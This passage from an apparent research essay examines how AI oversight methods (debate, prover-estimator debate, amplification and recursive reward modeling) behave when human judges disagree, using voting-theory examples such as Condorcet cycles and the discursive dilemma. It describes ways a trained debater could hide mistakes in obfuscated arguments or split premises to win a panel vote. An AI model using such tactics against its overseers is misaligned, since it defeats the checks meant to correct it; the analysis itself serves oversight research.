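The share of questions people get wrong depends on which questions they are asked. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could steer toward strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. UK AISI points out that developers can observe which questions the debaters end up asking, but must still make an assumption about how often people answer them correctly.

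A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare against. The reply was that on some questions, teams with more expertise and time could produce better answers, which would give some idea of the error rate. Otherwise, developers might raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little. The first suggestion is sensible for mistakes and missing facts, but it wouldn't help with the brother and sister choosing a care home. More time and expertise might well not change either one's mind, and their disagreement still wouldn't count as an error.

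### Estimates instead of accusations

The 2023 protocol requires Alice to write out all her reasoning, which may be far too long. She could instead give an outline and fill in only the parts that Bob questions, but then she can hide a mistake where nobody can find it. Suppose she says that a huge number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into sections, and claims that no section contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one of her claims is false. But finding the factor could take any computer too long, and Bob can't tell which section to challenge. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

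*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by having Bob give a probability for each of Alice's subclaims, so he can express doubt without locating the mistake. Alice picks one subclaim to break down further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They continue until they reach a question that people can answer. Alice earns points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error. If she has hidden a mistake that she can't find either, she doesn't know which way Bob is wrong and earns almost nothing.

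An honest Alice needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the main answer with probability at most ρε. When 66 out of 99 papers support a claim, as in the earlier example, about a quarter of those 66 would have to fail to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If the claim instead required 100 subclaims all to be true, ρ would be 100, because one failure is enough to change the answer, and if the failing subclaim is picked at random, each has only a 1% chance of being the one that fails. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an earlier definition of stability that had led to an error in the main theorem.

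K and ρ both limit how far small changes at the bottom of an argument can carry upward. But in the 2025 protocol, only an honest Alice needs her argument to be stable. A true claim may therefore fail because every argument for it is unstable, but an honest Bob can still defeat a false claim, on average, when Alice's argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the stability requirement a natural restriction where human judgment is imprecise, and suggest that computer-checked proofs could handle mathematics, where every step has to hold.

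That restriction may be hard to avoid. Li and colleagues proved that, for any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, the number of questions needed to find a flaw multiplies by about ρ at every level of the argument. With three levels, that is roughly 64 questions if ρ is 4 and a million if ρ is 100.

The 2025 theorem is less suited to a divided population, though, because it again assumes that human judgment gives one settled yes or no per question. Bob's 70% means that he is unsure of the answer, while Alice's three quarters in the caffeine debate meant that a quarter of the raters would answer differently, which she could be completely sure of. The scoring at the last step might carry over to a split population, since Alice gains nothing on average by betting either way if 70% of raters would say yes and Bob says 70%. But the theorem doesn't cover that case. It also applies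 only to questions where the right answer alone has a checkable proof, a condition the two caffeine plans would not meet.

### The cost of asking many people

If a developer wants thousands of people to check a step, it matters how much each of them has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must look at to decide a debate correctly. Suppose Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation of about a million steps, and Bob gives the location of one that is wrong. The judge reads about 20 bits for the location and three more for Alice's result at that step and its two inputs. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit to the location.

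More generally, they prove that debate can efficiently decide exactly those questions for which the number of bits the judge reads grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of that length, which is about 20 for an input of a million bits. Choosing at random what to read can lower this minimum by at most about three bits.

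Many people can judge a long debate without each spending much time on it, because each can read just one small part. This makes it easier to include a broader population of judges, since a busy doctor may have time for one paragraph but not for a whole report. In practice a rater would read more than 20 bits, such as the methods section of a caffeine study, but still only a tiny part of the review.

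The number of people who must be asked is separate from the amount each must read. The 2026 paper counts the bits of the transcript that are read, and its judge is one fixed function, so it doesn't matter who does the reading. The random choices it considers are about which parts of the transcript to read, not which person judges. When people disagree, the judge still has to estimate what share of them would say yes, and the number of answers needed still grows with K². If that number is 20 million, a shorter text reduces the reading for each answer, but 20 million people still have to be asked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the amount of work would change if the debate also had to ask people about their values.

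## Does a majority vote behave like a single judge?

A fixed panel of three costs far less than thousands of raters, and Theorem 1 allows it. But developers can't always treat the panel as one well-informed person, because three people who each hold consistent views can produce majorities that contradict one another. A debate before the panel can then end in a way that it wouldn't before any one member.

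### A family with no best destination

Suppose Alice and Bob debate the vacation question before a family of three who decide by majority. All three know the facts about passports and weather, and they rank the places like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Alaska | Bali | Hawaii |
| Father | Bali | Hawaii | Alaska |
| Daughter | Hawaii | Alaska | Bali |

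The mother and daughter prefer Alaska to Bali, the mother and father prefer Bali to Hawaii, and the father and daughter prefer Hawaii to Alaska. Each place beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the other. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Voting theorists call an option that beats every other a Condorcet winner, and this family doesn't have one.

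With a single traveller, Alice was safe if she opened with the best place. When the family votes, the second speaker always wins. If Alice says Alaska, Bob says Hawaii; if she says Bali, he says Alaska; and if she says Hawaii, he says Bali. The family can rank any two places, as the traveller can, but no ranking of all three agrees with its votes on the pairs.

After training, the system gives its opening answer without a debate. Alice loses whatever she says, so the reward gives her no reason to prefer one answer to another. Playing each debate twice, with the speakers swapped the second time, would give each debater one win. A handicap for the second speaker would make all three openings equally good.

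A longer debate wouldn't help either. If the debaters could name a new place at every turn, the family would change its vote at every turn. Irving and colleagues consider a debate to be failing if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, and they suggest checking for this by asking the judge's opinion along the way. That test would detect the family's changing votes, but it wouldn't show whether the judges were confused or just divided in this particular way.

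### Answering at the same time

Irving and colleagues also consider having both debaters speak at once, which turns the family's debate into rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Alice names Alaska, Bali and Hawaii with probabilities a, b and h. If Bob names Hawaii, he beats Alaska and loses to Bali, so his chance of winning minus his chance of losing is a − b. The difference is b − h if he names Alaska and h − a if he names Bali. These three differences add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all are zero, which happens only when Alice names each place a third of the time. Otherwise Bob can gain an edge, and the same is true for Alice against Bob.

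Voting theorists call this kind of solution a maximal lottery. It gives each option a probability of being picked. To compare two lotteries, each draws an option and voters choose between them. No other lottery would beat a maximal lottery on average in such votes. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule of their kind that meets two conditions. First, if two groups of voters separately arrive at the same lottery, the combined group must accept it. Second, if somebody adds variants of one option, such as a second resort in Bali, the chances of Alaska and Hawaii must stay the same.

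The probabilities needn't be equal. Suppose 40 raters out of 100 share the mother's ranking, 35 the father's and 25 the daughter's. Then 65 prefer Alaska to Bali, 75 prefer Bali to Hawaii and 60 prefer Hawaii to Alaska. If one randomly drawn rater judges each debate, the equilibrium is Alaska 50% of the time, Hawaii 30% and Bali 20%. If all 100 vote and the majority decides, each place again gets a third, because the size of each majority doesn't matter. The probabilities therefore depend on whether the developer draws one rater or takes a majority vote, even though the raters' opinions are the same.

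*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes training language models with maximal lotteries instead of a single score for each response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a related method called Nash learning from human feedback, in which a model competes against versions of itself until it approaches the equilibrium. Language models produce near-duplicate responses all the time, and the same paper points out that these can disturb a maximal lottery however similar they are, although exact duplicates don't.

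Whether a lottery is acceptable depends on the decision. Brandl and colleagues think it could suit coworkers choosing where to have lunch every day, but would be highly controversial in a presidential election. A family that travels every year would get a fair mixture over time, but if it takes only one trip, it gets a single answer and can't tell from it that two of the three members would rather go to another particular place.

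### How common are cycles?

If three people each rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or about 6%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, if people rank a model's responses at random, the probability of a cycle somewhere among them approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

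Real people don't rank at random, and a cycle among poor answers does no harm if some other answer beats them all. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that Condorcet's paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon". In a simulation they also report, with 15 voters and a pattern of preferences commonly used in political science, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% with fifty.

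So cycles are probably a minor problem for a panel that chooses among a few answers. Open-ended questions are riskier, because the debaters can choose from thousands of answers and training rewards them for finding one that beats whatever the opponent has said.

### Three judges and a contract

A panel can also contradict itself on yes-or-no questions if the questions are connected. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, take an example from legal scholarship in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

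| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority upholds both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

Suppose Alice claims in a debate that the defendant is liable. If the panel votes directly on that claim, Bob wins by two to one. If the rules instead make Alice state her premises and let Bob challenge one, Alice wins whichever he picks, because the panel upholds the contract by two to one, the breach by two to one, and the law that connects them to liability unanimously.

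The length of the debate would make no difference if any one of these judges decided alone. Judge 1 rejects liability when asked directly, and also sides with Bob if he challenges the breach. Judge 2 does the same, except that Bob has to challenge the contract instead. Judge 3 sides with Alice in both versions of the debate.

List and Pettit also describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. One doubts the danger, another doubts the device, and the third can't bear the loss. Each premise still passes by two to one, so a debate settled by majority votes on the premises would lead the panel to approve a sacrifice that all three members oppose.

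The result also depends on how Alice divides her argument. If she combines two premises into "the danger is serious and the device is effective", only one employee agrees, and Bob wins by challenging it. She does better if she keeps the premises separate, because the other two employees then outvote whoever objects to each one. A debater could learn to do this without saying anything false.

If each member of a three-person panel is equally likely to accept both premises, only the first, only the second or neither, the dilemma occurs in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9%. A larger panel can make the dilemma more likely. Suppose 60% of a population accept that there was a contract, 60% accept that it was breached, and the two opinions are unrelated. Only 36% accept both, so a panel of a thousand drawn at random from this population will almost certainly uphold each premise and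 reject the conclusion.

A panel can avoid contradicting itself by treating its earlier verdicts as binding, but then the outcome can depend on the order of the questions. Dietrich and List study this kind of sequential voting in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (2007). If the court votes first on the contract and then on the breach, it has to find the defendant liable. If it votes first on liability and then on the contract, it has to find that there was no breach, even though two of the three judges think there was one. In a debate, the debaters largely control the order because they choose which points to contest.

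### Other voting rules

For a single yes-or-no question, majority voting is hard to improve on. In a companion paper, also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit cite Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority voting is the only procedure for choosing between two options that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, such as giving every vote equal weight.

Connected questions are different. List and Pettit's 2002 theorem concerns rules that turn the members' opinions into verdicts for the group, and it places three conditions on such a rule:

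- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of opinions, provided each member's own opinions are consistent and complete.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which opinions.
- **Systematicity:** the verdict on each statement depends only on the votes on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The group's verdicts must also be complete (for every statement, the group accepts either the statement or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted). List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet all these conditions for a group of two or more people who judge two separate statements, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that claim.

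The court example shows why. "There was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "there was not both a valid contract and a breach" have two votes each, so under anonymity and systematicity the court must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the court rejects them all, completeness forces it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach, which implies that there was a contract, a claim it has just rejected. This argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also applies to a two-thirds rule or even a rule that follows the minority. For larger odd-numbered panels, the proof adds judges in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who accepts neither, which keeps the three counts equal.

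The vacation cycle is another case of the same problem. Dietrich and List show how to treat "Alaska is better than Bali" as a statement to vote on. The requirement that a group's rankings be consistent then links such statements logically.

A panel's combined answers can also be inconsistent when judges give numbers. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give the example of three economists who forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each economist's total is the product of their other two figures. The median forecasts are €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and €2,900 billion in total, but the first two multiply to €2,756 billion. A debater could get the higher total by asking the panel for it directly, or the lower one by asking for the two components and multiplying them. Using averages instead of medians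 wouldn't fix the mismatch.

### When a panel does act like one person

A panel's majority opinions are consistent if its members can be ordered in a certain way. Suppose three reviewers differ only in strictness, so that whenever one accepts a study, any more lenient reviewer does too. The majority then agrees with the middle reviewer on every study. List and Pettit prove more generally that if an odd number of people can stand in a row so that, on each statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it, then the majority's opinions are exactly those of the person in the middle.

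The same would be true of a family whose members each had an ideal temperature and ranked places by how close they came to it. Debating before that family would be the same as debating before the member whose ideal was in the middle, so the panel would behave like a single judge.

Contradictions can also become less likely as a panel grows, if the judges disagree because some are mistaken. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List prove that if the judges are independent and each is more likely than not to be right on every question, a large enough panel will almost certainly be right on all of them. Since the true answers can't contradict one another, the panel's answers won't either. But Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic. A judge who is right about each premise 60% of the time may be right about the conclusion less than half the time, as the 36% figure shows. If the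 judges disagree about values, a larger panel only measures that disagreement more precisely.

### Letting the premises decide

One remedy is to vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow. This gives up systematicity, because the panel no longer treats its conclusion like its other statements. Debates that end in leaf questions already work this way. Voting on the premises has an advantage when they are factual. If there was a valid contract and a breach, and 60% of a large population recognize each, a panel drawn from it will get both premises right and reach the correct conclusion, whereas a direct vote on liability would get it wrong.

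The panel still has to agree on which statements are premises. List and Pettit observe that there is no independent way to identify a premise, and one person's conclusion may be another's premise. In the safety-device example, a developer could prevent Alice from choosing a convenient division by fixing the premises in advance. This may be impractical for a hard question, since people often need the AI's help to see how the question divides.

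Judges may also have a reason to vote insincerely. Judge 1 thinks there was a valid contract but no breach, and so doesn't want the defendant held liable. By voting that there was no valid contract, Judge 1 can change the majority on that premise and get the preferred result. Dietrich and List (2026) prove that, for connected questions like these, any rule that treats the judges equally, gives consistent answers in every case and doesn't favour one set of answers over another can sometimes be manipulated. Manipulation is less of a worry with paid raters who don't care about the outcome than with representatives of groups that do.

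### Voting only on the conclusion

A panel could instead ignore the premises and vote on liability. In its simple form, this defeats the purpose of debate, because the judges were supposed to need help with the conclusion. But a developer could hold a separate debate before each judge and then count the verdicts. Bob would win before Judge 1 by challenging the breach and before Judge 2 by challenging the contract, but lose before Judge 3. The panel would then find the defendant not liable by two to one, as most of its members believe.

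This seems to be the most faithful way to use a panel on a single yes-or-no question, though it takes as many debates as there are judges. The court still has no reasons that a majority shares, since most of the judges believe there was a contract and most believe there was a breach. It also doesn't help the family, because "Alaska is better than Bali" is already a conclusion, and holding a separate debate before each parent and the daughter would produce the same cycle.

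The panel could also vote before the debate. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study a judge who announces in advance how likely each debater is to win for every pair of arguments they might present. In their example, a politician hears four historical cases from each of two economists and wants to reward the one with more evidence to draw on. To design the rule, the politician must know which economist should win in each possible state of the world. A panel could decide that by a majority vote on each state, and no cycle could arise because there are only two economists. Its members would still have to agree on how likely each state is.

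### Requiring more than a majority

If each judge has consistent preferences, three places cannot form a cycle when a win takes more than two thirds of the votes. In a cycle, Alaska would beat Bali, Bali would beat Hawaii and Hawaii would beat Alaska, with fewer than a third of the judges dissenting from each result. Even if no judge dissented twice, the dissenters would make up less than the whole panel, so at least one judge would agree with all three results. That judge's preferences would be inconsistent. With m options, the same argument rules out cycles if a win takes more than (m − 1)/m of the votes.

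List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, gives the argument for any k statements that contradict one another only when taken together. The threshold for accepting a statement must be more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. For example, if three premises together imply a claim, they can't all be true along with the claim's denial. But if four judges each reject a different one of these four statements, every statement gets 75% of the votes, and a 75% threshold would accept them all.

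The threshold soon gets close to unanimity:

| Options | Share of votes needed | Votes needed on a panel of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 2/3 | 9 |
| 4 | more than 3/4 | 10 |
| 6 | more than 5/6 | 11 |
| 12 | more than 11/12 | 12 |

Even with three options, deadlock would be common. If 70% of a population prefer one destination to another, a randomly drawn panel of 12 will reach the nine votes needed only about half the time. With a thousand destinations, any panel of up to a thousand people would have to be unanimous. List and Pettit say that in most situations a group that needed this much agreement to act would be in a state of "suspended animation".

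A debate also needs a rule for deadlocks. If Alice's opening answer stands unless Bob gets the required votes, she can defend any of the family's three places, so the debate returns whichever she names first. It would be better to let the debaters argue that the family has no settled preference, since this is true and the family might want to know it.

The number of votes required can differ from question to question. Dietrich and List's 2007 paper gives the exact condition for avoiding contradictions. It applies to every set of statements that can't all be true but would be consistent if any one were dropped. The vote thresholds for those statements must add up to more than the number of judges multiplied by one less than the number of statements. The court could require two votes to accept or reject either premise, two to find liability and three to reject it. The thresholds for the contract,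 the breach and the denial of liability would then add up to seven, which is more than three judges times two, or six. The court would accept both premises but give no verdict on liability. It would avoid contradicting itself but fail to draw a conclusion that follows from its own findings.

In *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, Nehring and Pivato (2013) propose that when majorities conflict, larger ones should override smaller ones. Among the 100 raters, the smallest majority is the 60 who prefer Hawaii to Alaska, and overriding it ranks Alaska first, Bali second and Hawaii third. This loses less than a deadlock would, but it can't help the family or the court, where the conflicting majorities are all two to one and so none is smaller than the others.

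### Correct by which procedure?

Theorem 1 holds for the court whether its debates are short or long. In the short version, the function H returns the panel's majority verdict on liability, and perfect play gives "not liable". In the long version, H returns the majority verdict on whichever premise Bob challenges, and perfect play gives "liable". Each answer is correct under its own procedure. The theorem's guarantee therefore holds if a developer fixes the panel, the voting rule, how claims divide into premises and where a debate stops.

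In the family example, the developer also has to define "best" for cases where every place loses to some other place. With an added rule such as "in a cycle, the mother's first choice wins", debate could find the right answer. Without one, an honest debater has no best place to name, though debate could still correctly establish that no place beats all the others.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that most of the judges would reach the same conclusion as the debate. A single consistent judge would always agree with the debate's outcome under perfect play. But with a panel, a developer could truthfully report that majorities had upheld every premise in favour of the safety device, even though all three employees still wanted the pay rise.

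## What happens to amplification and recursive reward modeling when evaluators differ?

A court that votes premise by premise can reach a conclusion that most of its judges reject. Amplification can fail in a similar way without any vote, because one answer may combine many people's work on different parts of the question.

Christiano and colleagues call the model in training X and the human expert H. Their training loop has four processes that run at the same time:

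1. H answers questions by splitting them and combining X's subanswers, and the developers record every decision H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
3. H′ takes over H's job and works through many more questions with X.
4. X learns to give the resulting answers directly.

At first X answers at random, so H can correctly answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers, and H can then use X to answer questions that break down into ones X has learned. Repeating this widens the range of questions they can answer.

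H′ saves a lot of human effort. In the experiments, X needed tens of millions of examples to learn a task from correct answers alone, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 queries to H. But the hand-written program that stood in for H followed one fixed procedure per task. One task was to find where an item ends up after many identical shuffles. The program split a question about 20 shuffles into two, first where the item would be after ten and then where an item in that position would be after ten more. Nobody could reasonably have preferred a different final answer, so the experiments give no evidence about contributors with different standards.

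A real task would probably need many contributors. Answering 24,000 queries at five minutes each would take one person 2,000 hours, about a working year, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more. In the comments on *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, one reader asked whether the model would imitate "a human" or "you specifically". Another replied that only a group of people could supply enough training data.

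### Copies of one person

Amplification is easier to analyse in an idealized form, where a transport planner, for example, has a machine that answers every question exactly as she would if she had the same machine. When she asks it a subquestion, she is in effect asking a copy of herself, who can consult further copies. Researchers call this HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". If training goes well, Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model, X, to approximate an "exponentially large team of copies of H", where H is the human.

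This team has one standard because every member is a copy of the same planner, who decides both how much a shorter wait is worth and how much construction noise matters. Her copies can still make mistakes, especially deep in the tree, where a copy may not know what the question is for, but they have no conflicting priorities to settle. Christiano and colleagues say copies of X have an advantage over human organizations because they bring no "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". That advantage is much weaker if X learned from a hundred planners who disagree.

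### A tram line that nobody would build

Christiano and colleagues say that comparing transit systems involves evaluating "intrinsic time preferences", meaning how much people care about the near future compared with the distant future. An invented example shows what can go wrong when evaluators differ on this. Suppose a tram line would cost €1,000 million to build and €40 million a year to run, and would bring benefits worth €50 million a year. Of the planners who contribute to the tree, 70% count costs and benefits over 60 years and 30% count them over ten.

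| Period for benefits | Period for costs | Benefits (€ million) | Costs (€ million) | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 60 years | 3,000 | 3,400 | no |
| 10 years | 10 years | 500 | 1,400 | no |
| 60 years | 10 years | 3,000 | 1,400 | yes |
| 10 years | 60 years | 500 | 3,400 | no |

No planner working alone would build the line. But if a randomly chosen planner handles each subquestion, the tree's answer is to build it 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). Whoever combines the subanswers sees only two totals, each correct by the standard of the planner who worked it out.

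The person who splits the question could prevent this by asking for both totals over 60 years. But they would have to notice that the period mattered, and they would be choosing it for everyone who answers the subquestions.

Longer chains make a mixture of standards more likely. If a path has five contested steps, each handled by a different contributor from the same 70/30 pool, all five will share a standard only 17% of the time (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵). A full tree with five levels and two subquestions under each question has 31 questions, and all 31 would be handled under the same standard in about one in 63,000 trees. Even if 99% of contributors held the same standard, only 73% of such trees would use one standard throughout.

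In a real tree, most steps wouldn't be contested. In an example from Leike and colleagues, a person estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark might ask for the population, and the answer doesn't depend on anybody's values. Mixing evaluators also does little harm if the argument is stable in the sense prover-estimator debate requires, meaning that changing a few subanswers rarely changes the conclusion.

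H′ doesn't solve the problem. If it reproduces the variety in its training records, it behaves much like a series of randomly chosen planners. It may stay consistent while working on one question, because its input includes the subquestions and subanswers so far, but it has no record of the standard it used elsewhere in the tree. If H′ always gives the most common response, it will count over 60 years every time. That fixes the tram example, but different people may form the majority on different questions, which is how the court contradicted itself.

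The mixture would also be hard to find afterwards. Training discards the breakdown into subquestions, so a user who got the answer "build the tram" could not inspect the subquestions behind it.

### One tree each, or one tree for everybody

A developer with a hundred planners could build a tree for each of them. All hundred trees would reject the tram. On a question where the period decided the answer, 70 trees would give one answer and 30 the other, and the developer would see the split. This takes a hundred times as much computation, but one version of H′ could be used for all the trees. It could learn from everybody's records, labelled by contributor, and then imitate whichever planner the developer named. With few records per person, it might fill the gaps with what most planners do.

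A single tree that anyone can contribute to takes less work. Ought (2020), a research organization, tested something close to this with arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. In this approach, called factored cognition, people try to solve a large problem by each working on a small piece with little knowledge of the rest. An expert read a whole review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true given the support. An argument passed only if every step did.

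Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, with at least four people judging each step. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Seeing the argument helped, but the judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so Ought had to decide which to follow. It ranked the estimates for each step from most to least sceptical and passed the step if the estimate at a chosen percentile was high enough.

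| Estimate used at each step | Needed to pass | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (most sceptical) | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, and few of the possible settings did much better. Choosing a percentile partly means choosing whose standard applies. At the 1st percentile, one very sceptical judge can defeat an argument, and that judge may be different at every step.

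Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotations that called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but that was hard to show in a short quotation. In other cases the claim itself was contestable. Of the 12 true claims that failed at the middle setting, Ought concluded that five were not clearly true or false, although an expert who had read the whole review had been at least 90% sure of each.

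Goldhaber and Evans tried a chain instead of a tree. They had 103 programmers work on 40 mathematical puzzles, and each spent ten minutes on a puzzle before handing the notes and code to the next person. The programmers solved four of the puzzles. One chain of 41 players carried a wrong line of code to the end because nobody had time to find it. The players were inexperienced and spread thinly over the puzzles, so this is weak evidence about how well such teams could do, but it shows how easily people inherit an early decision. The puzzles came from a website that could check the final answer, so the players knew that they had failed. A check like that could not have revealed that an early contributor had settled a contested question without mentioning it.

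### One tree with written instructions

A developer could also give every contributor the same written instructions, such as "count benefits and costs over 60 years". A planner who would prefer ten years can still follow that rule. Whoever writes the instructions then sets the standard, and has to foresee where contributors would differ, because people will fall back on their own standards wherever the instructions don't cover a case. Very detailed instructions also lose some of the benefit of using people, who can notice when a rule produces an absurd result.

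Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, came fairly close to this design. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. A program cut each book into sections, and the model summarized the sections, then the summaries, until only one summary was left. Wu and colleagues describe the method as both amplification and recursive reward modeling. Trained labelers wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, with instructions to judge quality for a given length.

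To test the result, two labelers read each of 40 popular new books and rated the model's summaries of it. They agreed about which summaries were better nearly 80% of the time. Two people drawn from a 70/30 population would agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so these labelers were much less divided than the planners in the tram example. A split of about 89 to 11 on every comparison would produce 80% agreement. Even then, a path of five contested steps would be uniform only 56% of the time. The 80% figure also doesn't separate carelessness from differences in taste.

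The summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries at any single stage because they accumulated errors from every stage. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand for a dance, but the model, which saw only part of the chapter, mistakenly wrote that somebody had asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues also worry that summaries will miss a love or resentment that builds up through many small hints, each too minor for a chapter summary. Readers can reasonably differ about which hints are too minor. Once a lower stage has left a hint out, a labeler comparing summaries at a higher stage can't put it back. The labeler isn't supposed to try, since the instructions are to judge a summary only against the text the model was given.

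### From a helper's training to the final reward

Leike and colleagues base recursive reward modeling on the assumptions that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, since judging a bare "yes" can be as hard as answering the question, but think the second assumption holds again if the user also wants an explanation.

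"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" considers only one user, but argues that the method would work whatever that user's preferences were, given enough feedback. That is plausible for any one standard, but raters who disagree have no single set of intentions for the method to learn, however much feedback they give.

One of their examples is an agent that runs experiments and writes research papers. A helper reviews each paper and reports whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the paper is clear, novel and interesting. Suppose that 70% of the raters who train the helper find papers that repeat earlier experiments dull, while 30% find them valuable. A reward model trained on their comparisons will give a higher score to reports that call such papers dull. The helper then scores best by calling all of them dull, so its reports no longer reflect the view of the other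 30%.

Next, a user evaluates papers using the helper's reports. This user may value repeated experiments, but reads in a report that a paper is "correct, clear, not interesting" and gives it a low mark without studying it. A second reward model learns from these marks, and the agent that writes the papers stops repeating experiments. The user never decided that it should, and nobody could tell from the final marks alone where the preference came from.

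The helper could avoid some of this by describing instead of evaluating. It could report that the paper repeats an earlier experiment with three times as many participants, and let the user decide whether that is interesting. But someone still has to choose which facts to report, as with the hints in the novel. Leike and colleagues stress that the list of things to assess must be exhaustive, because an agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. They suggest having one agent propose the list and another look for omissions. Raters who disagree about what matters would also disagree about what counts as an omission.

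Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes would grow along the chain of agents. They think that if developers could keep the mistakes small, one could make an argument like a proof by induction, in which the first agent is aligned with the user and each aligned agent helps to train another. With several users, "aligned" can mean different things at different steps. The helper may be faithful to its raters and the next agent to the user's marks, so every step succeeds but the last agent still does something the user wouldn't want. Leike and colleagues also suggest using several helpers to catch one another's mistakes, but this works less well when raters disagree, because helpers trained by the same raters will tend to share the majority's view.

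### More exposed than debate, and less

Irving and colleagues see debate and amplification as closely related. The main difference is that the questioner in amplification learns from subquestions that people wrote, while the questioner in debate is an opponent trained to win. Amplification is therefore more exposed to differences among people, because they supply the questions as well as the verdicts.

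Amplification can also need many more verdicts than debate. The vacation debate can be settled in two turns, but Irving and colleagues point out that an amplification tree for the same question gets deeper as the number of places grows. With 1,024 places, a knockout tournament takes ten rounds. Suppose 70% of people always prefer the warmer of two places, 30% always prefer the colder, and a random person decides each match. The warmest place then wins the tournament less than 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). About half the time the winner is one of the 30 or so warmest places, so the outcome isn't terrible for the majority. But in a debate before one randomly chosen judge, Alice learns to name the warmest place, because it wins 70% of the time whatever Bob says.

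An opponent also helps when a single argument mixes standards. In a debate about the tram, Bob could win by pointing out that the benefits cover 60 years and the costs only ten. In amplification, no one has a particular reason to look for this mismatch. In recursive reward modeling, the user might ask a helper to check for it, but would have to think of it first.

In other ways debate is more vulnerable to differences between evaluators. It gets one verdict on the whole exchange, while amplification gets feedback on each step. A developer who reads the records of H's decisions could discover that planners use different periods, but a win or a loss doesn't show which step divided the judges. Debaters also have a reason to steer toward a contested leaf question if they expect the judge to side with them on it, because it may decide the whole verdict. In ordinary amplification, nobody gains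 by choosing one subquestion over another, and the other subanswers may outweigh a contested one.

Irving and colleagues suggest combining debate with amplification by training amplification's questioner to expose inconsistencies in the answers. Such a questioner would soon learn to ask what period each of the tram's totals covers. The planners would then know that the totals cover different periods, but they would still have to choose between 10 years and 60.

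## Do panels of judges make fewer mistakes than one judge?

When planners disagree because one of them has misread a table of construction costs, the dispute has a right answer, and a panel may be more likely to find it than any one of its members. But no vote among the planners could show that 60 years was the correct period for the tram, because they were choosing a standard.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

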